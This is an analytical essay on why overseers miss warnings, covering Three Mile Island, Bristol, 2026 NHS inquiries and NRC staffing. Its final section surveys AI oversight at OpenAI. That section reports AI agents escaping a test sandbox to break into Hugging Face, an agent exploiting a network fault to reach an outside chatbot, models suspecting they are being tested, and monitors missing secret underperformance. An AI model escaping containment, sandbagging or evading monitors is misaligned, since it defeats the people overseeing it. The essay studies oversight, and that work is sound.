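|---|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Colleagues at the company | A colleague disagreed, and operators got no new instructions |
| January 1978 | An NRC official | Others at the NRC | The NRC did not tell power companies |
| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Managers at the company | The question passed between departments |
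| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company | Babcock & Wilcox, and also the NRC and its advisory committee | The manufacturer took nine months to reply, and nobody told other power companies |
| 1978 to March 1979 | An NRC inspector | His superiors, then two commissioners | Five months without action, then a meeting a week before the accident |

Kelly's memo, "Customer Guidance on High Pressure Injection Operation", is among the exhibits in the NRC's copy of the hearing transcript. He wanted the company to tell operators when it was safe to turn off the emergency water. J. F. Walters replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done what they were trained to do, and he worried about overfilling the system. Walters had made the same mistake as the operators, so he failed to understand the warning rather than refusing to act on it.

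The failure to act on Dunn's memo is harder to excuse. Dunn wrote that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed an instruction for operators. In August another manager asked a different department whether following it might overfill the system. A few engineers could probably have answered that question in a few days, but the company still had not settled it when the accident happened.

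The NRC could also have passed the warning on. But it published its account of the Davis-Besse incident under the heading "valve malfunction" and did not say that the operators had cut off the water, so a reader at another plant would have learned only to check the valve.

Power companies had to send the NRC reports of important incidents, but its inspection office had no formal way of reviewing them and relied on individuals to remember earlier cases. The commission found that the NRC had no systematic method for finding signs of danger in the information it received. Congress's auditors had reported the same problem in 1978, and the NRC had not corrected it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and although a clerk could have counted these failures, nobody was assigned to do it.

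The advisory committee had also recommended in 1976 that more kinds of accident be studied. The staff filed this as a "generic issue", and it was still unresolved when the plant received its operating licence two years later. The commission found that the NRC had a history of leaving such issues open for many years.

Few of the people who could have alerted every plant seem to have both seen the warning and understood it. The two commissioners thought the inspector's complaint deserved further study, but they heard it far too late. Later in 1979, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience and chose Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley engineer, to run it.

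### Bristol's anaesthetist

Stephen Bolsin's warnings about children's heart surgery went to people who could have checked them. Bolsin joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in 1988 and came to think that the operations took too long and that too many babies died. In 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, who was about to become chief executive of the hospital's trust. Roylance was a doctor, but he thought clinical results were the clinicians' responsibility. The most senior of those clinicians was James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons whose results worried Bolsin. Wisheart later became the trust's medical director.

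Bolsin then collected figures with a colleague, Andrew Black, and by 1993 he was showing them to senior anaesthetists and surgeons. Some took them seriously. The professor of heart surgery, Gianni Angelini, went to Roylance, who again left the matter to the doctors. In 1994 Bolsin gave the figures to Peter Doyle, a medical officer at the Department of Health. Doyle filed them without studying them and wrote to Angelini, who replied that the hospital was dealing with the problem. In January 1995 the doctors met to discuss whether to operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Only Bolsin objected. Joshua died during the operation, and the hospital then brought in outside reviewers.

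In its 2001 report, the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy, examined who should have been monitoring the quality of surgery at the hospital. The national group that funded specialist centres thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, while the college thought the funding group or the hospital was. The inquiry concluded that nobody was, and that there had been no real external system for doing so.

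This may explain the civil servant's conduct better than the chief executive's. In 1998 the GMC struck both Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register, rejecting Roylance's defence that clinical matters were not his responsibility. It could judge Roylance only because he was a registered doctor, and could not have disciplined a chief executive who wasn't one for the same conduct.

In 2002 Bolsin wrote to the BMJ about Spiegelhalter's finding that Bristol's low volume of operations explained little of its excess deaths. He thought the case for the review he had sought was now beyond dispute, and he suspected that hospital managers had interfered with the outside reviewers of 1995. Bolsin had an obvious interest in being proved right. The statistics support his claim about the need for a review but have no bearing on whether managers interfered.

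### Three hospital inquiries in 2026

The inquiry into urology services in Northern Ireland's Southern Health and Social Care Trust, which reported on 24 June this year, began after concerns about a consultant, Aidan O'Brien. It found him to be a skilled surgeon who did not set out to cause harm. But patients suffered serious harm from failures in diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, and the inquiry's chair, Christine Smith, said managers had known of issues in his practice for years without satisfactorily addressing them, according to Black's *Patients failed amid systemic governance failures*. In *Trust welcomes Urology Services Inquiry Report Publication* (2026), the trust's medical director apologised for missed chances to intervene. The inquiry also blamed weak systems that did not detect risks early, so some of the failure came before anyone had a clear warning.

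In England, Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care at Nottingham covered about 2,500 families. NHS England commissioned it in 2022 to replace a regional review that families no longer trusted, according to *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)* (Coates-Walker and Mills, 2026). The Florence Nightingale Foundation reports that 22% of the maternity cases examined raised significant or major concerns. Between 2015 and 2022, the Nottingham trust had itself commissioned six outside reviews of its maternity services, all of which were critical and none of which led to lasting change.

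The managers had been warned, because they had commissioned six reviews that were critical. Board members, however, did not consistently see significant problems, and senior midwives had no direct access to them. In the Chartered Governance Institute's *Ockenden review holds governance lessons for boards across the NHS*, its chief executive, Linda Ford, says that boards received reassurance instead of evidence they had tested, and describes a reluctance to ask hard questions. The directors therefore lacked some of the information and made too little use of what they had.

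More than 830 current and former staff spoke to the Ockenden review, according to its *Final Report of the Independent Review* (2026). But Ockenden could not compel anyone to give evidence. Half of the 60 senior executives and directors she approached refused to answer questions, according to a Sunday Times report cited by the New Statesman (2026). The review can therefore show that warnings did not lead to change, but it is less able to show what the people in charge were thinking.

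The Thirlwall Inquiry, which did have legal powers to compel evidence, examined how the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to suspicions about Lucy Letby, a nurse later convicted of murdering seven babies and trying to murder others. Her appeals failed, and her lawyers have asked the Criminal Cases Review Commission to review her convictions. The inquiry reported on 15 September and found "a complete failure" to protect babies on the unit, although doctors had repeatedly raised concerns (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). It concluded that earlier action could have saved some of the babies.

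One early warning came from a risk officer who noticed that Letby was a common factor in most of the deaths. According to an opening statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), the officer remembered her manager being dismissive when she reported this. The manager remembered cautioning her not to speak too publicly about something unproven, and believing that the executives were already dealing with it. If the manager's account is right, she understood the warning but did nothing more because she thought someone else was acting on it.

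The executives had less excuse than most hospital managers for not following the medicine, because the chief executive had trained as a nurse and the medical and nursing directors worked with him on the case. Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the inquiry criticised all three for not taking the paediatricians seriously and for protecting the hospital's reputation. In closing submissions to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), the senior managers accepted that their relationship with the paediatricians had broken down, and the medical director had called the breakdown in communication one of the greatest regrets of his career. Ham complains that the inquiry said too little about the board. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, the board's non-executive directors included accountants and people from business, and the hospital's annual reports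 strongly emphasised finance.

### Who understood and who could act

In all of these cases, somebody had seen the danger in advance, but the people with the power to act had not always understood it:

| Case | Who had seen the danger | What the people with power knew |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A few engineers and an inspector | Most had not heard the warning or had misunderstood it |
| Bristol | Bolsin and some colleagues | The chief executive had heard it several times |
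| Southern Trust | People inside the trust, for years | Managers knew of problems, though perhaps not their full extent |
| Nottingham | Six outside reviews, as well as families | Managers had the reviews, but the board saw only part of the problem |
| Chester | Paediatricians and a risk officer | The executives knew of the suspicion and did not act on it for a long time |

On this evidence, Bristol, the Southern Trust and Chester were mainly failures to act. At Nottingham, managers failed to act, while the board's failure was partly due to a lack of access to information. Three Mile Island was mostly a failure to understand, made worse because the few people who did understand could not get an answer.

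This count probably exaggerates how often overseers ignore what they know. When nobody foresaw a disaster, investigators have no warning memo to find, and families are more likely to win a public inquiry if they can point to ignored complaints. The German supervisors who approved over-optimistic bank models, for example, seem to have missed the problem, and no public inquiry exposed them.

### Why people did not act

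Often nobody had a clear duty to act. At Babcock & Wilcox, Dunn's warning stalled between departments, and at Bristol each body thought quality was another's responsibility. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* proposes a one-page protocol to fix this, for managers who hear that a member of staff may be deliberately harming patients. If the suspicion is raised in good faith, managers must act at once, whether or not they believe it. The only exception is a claim that is obviously irrational or malicious, and the manager must record that judgement. The inquiry also wants every hospital board to monitor all deaths of babies and children.

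Deference to status is a good explanation for why the warnings at Bristol were not acted on, because an anaesthetist was questioning a surgeon who also held senior management posts. It does not explain Chester well, where managers overruled the consultants who raised the alarm. A doctor's seniority does not seem to help much when the decision is up to executives who have already made up their minds.

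Reassurance is attractive because it ends an awkward inquiry with little effort. Doyle asked a professor at Bristol whether the hospital was dealing with its problem, and took the answer as a reason not to read the figures. Doyle could have asked for the latest death rates and compared them with another hospital's, which would have taken more time but would not have depended on trusting the professor's answer.

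The person who has to answer a warning may have something to lose by confirming it, as Wisheart did at Bristol. Power companies and manufacturers had a financial reason not to report safety problems that might lead to stricter rules, partly because they did not know which of them would have to pay. Hospitals have a similar reason not to report problems that could damage their reputations.

Overseers also risk more by acting on a false warning than by failing to act on a true one. An executive who removes an innocent nurse faces a grievance within weeks, whereas one who waits may never hear about the matter again. Whistleblowers take risks too. Bolsin left for a job in Australia, and employees who dissent inside AI companies may also risk their careers.

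### How much of this is hindsight

The people who received these warnings can reply that the important ones are easy to pick out only afterwards. Inquiry panels always know the outcome, and there is good evidence from medicine that knowing it biases judgement. In 1991 the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and two colleagues reported an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists judged the care in a set of real cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of judgements that the care was appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

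The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose a regulator receives 3,000 incident reports a year, three of which point to a serious accident. A reviewer who flags 90% of the important reports and 5% of the others will flag about 153, of which fewer than three matter. An official who ignores any one of the flagged reports will nearly always be right. But if a second reviewer, equally accurate and working independently, rechecks them, only about ten remain, and about a quarter of those are important. A regulator that receives too many warnings should therefore have the flagged reports reviewed again rather than ignore them, but the NRC had no system even for the first review.

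Repeated warnings can serve the same purpose as a second reviewer if they are independent. The warnings after Davis-Besse were only partly independent. In a deposition in the NRC's archive, Dunn agreed that he and Kelly had been discussing their concern before Kelly wrote his memo, so their two memos should count as little more than one warning.

The defence that a mistake is obvious only in hindsight is stronger for the operators, who had minutes to act and faced a hundred alarms, than for Babcock & Wilcox, which had more than a year to act on a danger Dunn had already described in writing. The company needed only to send its customers a page of instructions. If engineers had checked the instructions first, they would have done little harm even if Dunn had been wrong.

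How sure an overseer should be before acting depends on these costs. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, H the harm of ignoring a true one and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is better on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + H).

If leaving a dangerous nurse on a ward is 100 times worse than moving an innocent one to other work for a few months, a manager should act when the chance of guilt is above about 1%. This is the best argument for the Thirlwall protocol, because a manager who thinks a suspicion is probably false may still be obliged to act on it. The argument therefore does not depend on whether Letby's convictions stand.

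By the same formula, a hospital using a 1% threshold could move up to 99 innocent people for every guilty one, and a unit that loses experienced nurses becomes more dangerous for its patients. Staff might also hesitate to raise a doubt if they know that doing so will get a colleague removed at once. Private Eye's *The Lucy Letby Case* proposes a single investigating body, independent of the health service, that would continuously monitor data and safety concerns and weed out mistaken complaints. Such a body could reduce false alarms, but only if it worked quickly, because the protocol would keep the accused person away from patients in the meantime.

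New duties may not change much by themselves. In its closing submission to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) said there were many examples of governments accepting inquiries' recommendations without getting the change they expected. The inquiry's lawyers compiled a table of health inquiries from the past 30 years, and the Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) published a version in February in which the government noted what it had implemented. An inquiry's recommendations are also a warning to an overseer, so somebody has to check whether the overseer has acted on them.

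## Whether oversight weakened gradually, failed suddenly or was never there

It is hard to know whether an earlier board at Nottingham would have handled six critical reviews any better. The board may have got worse at overseeing maternity care over the years, or it may never have been good at it. The remedy depends on which is true, because regular measurement can catch a slow decline in time but cannot give a board an ability it never had.

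An overseer's ability to oversee, its belief in that ability and the visible harm can change at different speeds. The SEC's inspections of Bear Stearns lapsed a year before the firm collapsed, and the firm's reported capital looked healthy throughout. Dating the oversight failure from the collapse would put it at least a year too late.

### How a slow decline can look sudden

Suppose one serious error arises each year. A regulator catches 99% of such errors in the first year, 98% in the second, and so on down to 90% in the tenth. Its chance of missing an error rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. But the chance that it misses nothing in the whole decade is

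0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × … × 0.90 = 0.57.

The regulator will therefore probably finish the decade with a perfect record and more confidence than it had at the start. If the decline continues at the same pace, the regulator will more likely than not have missed its first error by the twelfth year. The failure will look sudden to the public, and investigators may waste time looking for whatever changed that year.

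Other histories can lead to the same 90%:

| What happens to the share of errors caught | First year | Tenth year | Chance of no uncaught error in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Falls by one point a year | 99% | 90% | 57% |
| Drops suddenly in the tenth year | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| Low from the start | 90% | 90% | 35% |

Ten clean years are weak evidence that nothing has declined. An overseer who first thought a slow decline was as likely as no decline should still put the chance of a slow decline at 38% after those ten years.

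A single accident is also weak evidence of which history occurred. Suppose an investigator thought the last three histories in the table equally likely, and the first uncaught error then comes in the tenth year. The investigator should now give the slow decline a 33% chance, the sudden drop 47% and the low start 20%. To tell them apart more reliably, the investigator needs evidence about the regulator's work in the years when nothing went wrong.

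### Sorting the cases

Erosion is a gradual loss of the capacity to oversee, either because the overseer loses skill or because the specialists' work outgrows it. A step change is a sudden loss, for example after a new rule, a run on a bank or the departure of key staff. In other cases the capacity was missing from the start. The executives at Chester, who knew of the suspicions about Lucy Letby, fit none of these groups because they had the capacity and did not use it.

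| Overseer and task | Pattern | Dates | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies judging mortgage securities | Erosion | about 1998 to 2006 | The products became more complex and the loans riskier |
| German supervisors judging banks' capital | Step change | from 2007 | A new rule tied capital to estimates that were hard to check |
| SEC supervising Bear Stearns | Mostly missing from the start, then two step changes | 2005, March 2007, March 2008 | Few staff and untested authority, then no inspections, then a run |
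| Nuclear regulators estimating the risk of a meltdown | Missing from the start, later built up | 1950s to 1990 | Little data and no sound method at first |
| NRC learning from incidents at other plants | Missing from the start | 1975 to 1979 | No system for reviewing reports |
| National bodies monitoring heart surgery at Bristol | Missing from the start | 1984 to 1995 | Each body thought another was doing it |
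| Health authorities monitoring deaths among family doctors' patients | Missing from the start | until Harold Shipman's arrest in 1998 | Nobody had the figures |
| Boards at Nottingham and the Southern Trust | Unclear | before and after 2015 | Little evidence of how good earlier oversight was |

Some of these labels are debatable. Before 2007, a German supervisor could check a bank's capital requirement with simple arithmetic, so the new rule was a sudden change for bank supervision as a whole. But supervisors had never been able to check default estimates well, so for that narrower task, effective oversight was missing from the start.

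The rating agencies are the best example of oversight weakening gradually, which could happen even if their analysts got no worse. But the agencies may have been just as weak in 1998. House prices kept rising for years afterwards, so nobody found out how the earlier models would have performed if prices had fallen.

A bank run can cause harm and weaken a regulator's ability to respond at the same time. The SEC may have had the power to make Bear Stearns raise capital, but that power was of little use once lenders were pulling out every day.

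In most of the cases that can be classified, the capacity for oversight was wholly or mostly missing from the start. This is surprising because the best-known theories of disaster are about slow decline.

### What Vaughan, Rasmussen and Perrow would expect

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, decided that the rings still had enough safety margin and approved further flights. They found more damage over the next few years, and each time they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

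In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that people mostly followed the rules while their idea of a normal flight gradually changed, and she rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The operators at Three Mile Island got used to an overheated pipe in much the same way, though over weeks instead of years.

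If Vaughan is right, overseers lose the ability to evaluate long before they lose access or authority. They see and record each warning sign but no longer treat it as a warning. Her theory fits the night before the launch less well, when engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold and their managers overruled them. Vaughan answers that the engineers' data looked weak by the standards everyone had come to accept.

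Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation moving inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, gives its staff more work than they can manage, or has an accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, so both tend to push the organisation towards an accident. Having several independent barriers against accidents can make this worse, because someone who weakens one sees no harm and doesn't learn how close the organisation is to an accident.

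Rasmussen's drift is also gradual, but a tight deadline or a budget cut should speed it up, and a strong push for safety should slow it down. The accident may follow from an ordinary slip that would have been harmless a few years earlier.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, developed his theory after studying Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that in some systems, the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident even if nobody's standards have slipped. On this view, the capacity to prevent such accidents was never there, and the accident develops within minutes or hours. Extra safety equipment may not help, since it adds parts that can interact.

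Three Mile Island is an awkward example for Perrow because people could have foreseen it. Andrew Hopkins pointed out in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that nearly the same sequence of events had happened at Davis-Besse 18 months before. Perrow is right that capacity was often missing from the start, but the reasons in the table are mostly more mundane than his. Nobody had collected the death rates, or nobody had the job of reading the reports.

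### Why inquiries tend to find decline

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards. They nearly always find shortcuts, ignored memos and slipping standards, but an equally thorough inquiry into an organisation that had no disaster might find just as many.

Working backwards from a failure can also make oversight seem to have weakened when it hadn't. Suppose a regulator catches 99% of serious errors in a good year and 90% in a bad one, and that each year is equally likely to be good or bad. About 91% of missed errors will then come in bad years. Averaged over missed errors, the regulator's catch rate will be 90.8% in the year of the miss and 94.5% in the year before. An inquiry that compared the two would conclude that oversight had weakened by nearly four points, although there was no trend.

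Comparing organisations that failed with others that did not avoids this problem. The analysis of Bristol did so, and the study of German bank models did not start from failed banks. Neither found a slow decline in the organisation itself. Two studies are far too few to show that drift is rare, but they give reason to doubt that it causes most disasters.

By contrast, in the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant because these had good safety records. They found that people there constantly looked for small failures and let junior staff stop dangerous work. But luck may also have contributed to those records, so choosing organisations for their success can mislead just as choosing them for their failures can.

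### The NRC's staff since 2024

The NRC may be losing capacity now, so its case can be studied before the outcome is known. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the White House wants to cut another 196 posts, or 7%, in 2027. That implies a workforce of about 2,800 in the 2026 budget, and the 500 already lost equal more than a sixth of that.

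Most of the loss seems to have come quickly. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59. If he and GAO counted the same way, the agency shrank by about 28 people a month in that period and about six a month in the rest of GAO's two years. Crowell also said that the most senior and experienced people had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. This looks more like a sudden loss than a gradual one, at least in specialties where only one or two people had the necessary knowledge.

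Some of the shrinkage was deliberate. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the presidential order of May 2025 required the agency to reorganise and reduce its staff, though it allowed some functions, such as licensing new reactors, to grow. The dismissal of Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 also helped leave the commission with three members instead of five, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts “unprecedented position* (2025). All five seats were filled again by the May hearing.

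The NRC's leaders acknowledge the staff losses but do not accept that these have weakened the agency. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told the senators that attrition had been above average but that the agency was still doing its job by "working smarter, not harder". He wants it to drop work that contributes little to safety, which he called doing "less with less". Commissioner Douglas Weaver said that reviewers now spend their time on what really affects safety and that the agency was trying to hire about 80 people.

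GAO was less satisfied with the response. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the NRC had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people. Officials told GAO they had just finished a reorganisation and first needed to work out which skills they lacked. The planning tool for this is late, and the NRC now expects to finish it by the end of December. The agency also had no measure of whether the new powers were helping it hire and keep staff. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) adds that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations GAO marked as priorities in May 2025, in areas including the licensing of advanced reactors.

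### Faster reviews with fewer people

The NRC's best evidence that it is coping is its speed. Its *Licensing Efficiencies* page, last updated in December 2025, lists six completed safety reviews that took a total of 99 months instead of the planned 122. The agency reviewed TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of 27, and used 11% fewer resources than expected. In May the NRC (2026) described itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety".

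Some of the time saved has an innocent explanation. The NRC reviewed the second of two reactors from the company Kairos quickly, for example, partly because staff reused environmental work from the first. The NRC also set the planned times itself, so its estimates may have been generous. But a review can also finish early because the reviewers checked less. The finishing date doesn't show why a review finished early, and a flaw in a new reactor design might not appear for decades.

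Crowell told the senators that the agency can meet its tight deadlines because it is reviewing applications more or less one at a time, and that reviewing several different designs at once will be harder. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, made an argument close to Rasmussen's. He warned that schedule pressure could begin to determine outcomes and that people are more likely to make errors when they hurry through complex work.

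The same staff are also rewriting the rules. *Nuclear EOs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC had 33 rulemakings under way in May. It normally handles three to six a year. Work that usually takes five to seven years will take about two. Nieh denied that the agency was rushing and said people had discussed many of the changes for a very long time.

One new rule reduces how much the NRC has to test for itself. Since October, companies have been able to support an application with data from reactor projects at the energy and defence departments, as Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports. Nieh had promised in May that there would be no rubber-stamping, but FedScoop noted that he did not directly answer senators' questions about how the NRC would check the data. The rule sensibly avoids repeating good experiments, but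 it also means the NRC will rely more on evidence from the Energy Department, which has an interest in the result because it is trying to speed up the building of reactors.

### How the NRC uses AI in its reviews

AI is part of the NRC's plan to do more with fewer people. Staff use a chatbot to find precedents and compare documents, and by December 2025 the agency was testing its own generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. The inspector general's office reported that the NRC had also introduced SimplifAI, a tool that helps staff find information and draft text. In June 2026 the agency's deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said that the technology was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

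The most ambitious use is an assistant for technical reviewers. According to an NRC slide presentation, the assistant compares a new application with earlier ones, checks it against reviewers' past questions, extracts the relevant licensing information and supplies templates for the evaluation. The staff developing the assistant were also reconsidering which questions reviewers still need to ask.

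A tool like this could make up for some of the lost experience. An engineer who has since retired might have remembered that a similar pump caused trouble in 1994, and a good search of old documents could find the same fact for a newcomer. The tool probably helps most with applications that resemble earlier ones, such as licence renewals. A sodium-cooled reactor has few American precedents, so the past questions may leave out an important one.

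The tool also makes reviewers more alike, so ten engineers who rely on it may all miss the same flaw, much as two pumps can fail together because one technician serviced both. New staff may also learn less if the software does the comparisons that used to teach them what a normal application looks like. Measuring how long reviews take would not reveal either problem.

The inspector general's office said in December 2025 that the NRC still had to develop a framework for using AI. The agency already had a strategic plan and rules of behaviour for staff. Comparing how many flaws reviewers find with and without the AI tool would provide more useful evidence.

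### Measuring capacity before an accident

An overseer can test how well it catches errors by planting some. The NRC could take old applications, add a known flaw to each, and give them to reviewers who do not know which ones are tests. With 50 planted errors, a team that catches 99% would usually miss none or one, while a team that catches 90% would miss about five. If the agency flagged any team that missed three or more, it would flag the weaker team 89% of the time and the stronger one 1.4% of the time. If real applications contained one serious error a year, the agency would need 50 years to learn as much from them.

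Airport security has used this method to find failures without waiting for an attack. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

The same test can measure how confident reviewers are in their own work, if they estimate what share of the planted errors they caught before seeing their scores. A team that expects 98% and gets 90% would learn that it is overconfident before an accident exposes the problem. The NRC could also run some of the tests with the AI tools switched off to find out whether its staff can still do the work without them.

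Someone has to invent planted errors, so they may be easier to find than real ones. A second method uses real flaws and two teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an application, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, for a total of around 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. If the teams have the same training, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. The NRC's staff and its advisory committee could supply the two lists, but the committee is about to review fewer applications.

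Other useful figures are cheaper to collect:

- **Depth of expertise.** The NRC could count the specialties in which only one or two people are able to review a design. GAO already tracks shortages in critical jobs at the Energy Department's office for cleaning up nuclear waste. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026) reports that the office shrank from 1,272 people to 856 between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years and had an overall vacancy rate of 45%.
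- **Inspections completed.** The NRC already charts how many of its planned inspection hours it has carried out. A shortfall would be an early warning, though the agency can also avoid one by planning fewer hours.
- **Hours spent.** The Senate Appropriations Committee asked in September how many staff hours each new rule had taken and would take, broken down by office. The answer could show whether the rule changes are taking engineers away from reviews and inspections.
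- **Staff objections.** The committee also asked for formal dissents. A fall in their number could mean that staff agree more, that the people who used to object have retired, or that those who remain are afraid to speak up, so somebody would have to interview them to find out.

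## How people oversee AI now and what has been measured

An AI developer can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch, as the NRC could, and researchers have begun to run similar tests. Most oversight of advanced AI currently happens inside the companies that build it, using methods that largely resemble those of banks, reactor owners and hospitals.

### What developers check themselves

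In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how OpenAI applies defence in depth to its models. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes (sealed computing environments). Once staff use a model for real work, the company relies more on monitoring and on the model's training to behave as intended. For public release, OpenAI adds protection against users who want to do harm.

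An OpenAI model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal advisory group can examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The reviewers therefore belong to the organisation they check, like the staff who validate a bank's models under SR 26-2.

The monitoring is mostly automatic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Unresolved doubt is therefore a reason to stop, as it should be at a reactor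 licensing hearing. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

An incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. During training, an agent used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. That is five times the limit for the most serious alerts, though OpenAI may not have classed this alert as one of them. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

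OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system itself fails. The system does not shorten the time staff take to decide, which the 35 seconds exclude.

OpenAI also wants to use safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in new and complex ways each time they become more capable. A safety case also needs a reader who is able and willing to reject it. In nuclear power a regulator has this role, but OpenAI's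 reviews are internal.

Tests and monitors both have weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. OpenAI reported in November that its monitors had mostly failed to detect when a model secretly underperformed on safety research.

### Outside evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

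OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR published its report in late August, and another research group, Redwood Research, published its own. Like the NRC's advisory committee, such evaluators can find a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it. They also depend on the developer for much of the information they see.

In October, a dispute broke out over how OpenAI's staff had dealt with METR. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

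The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

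The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially when its models can find security flaws, and the researchers could have broken a rule while trying to improve safety. But Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation and Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, so OpenAI lost people central to two of its methods of oversight. If the remaining staff are unsure what they may share, an evaluator could learn less even if the company never formally restricts the evaluator's access.

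Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to continue its pause on models until independent oversight exists. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. But if developers can choose and pay those auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies.

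### The human-oversight duty in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

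Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand when to intervene and have enough control to do it. Otherwise, oversight creates an illusion of control, and the overseer is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They recommend several layers of oversight. For an AI that reads brain scans, a radiologist could correct individual reports, a developer could watch for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer could require the hospital to have the system retrained.

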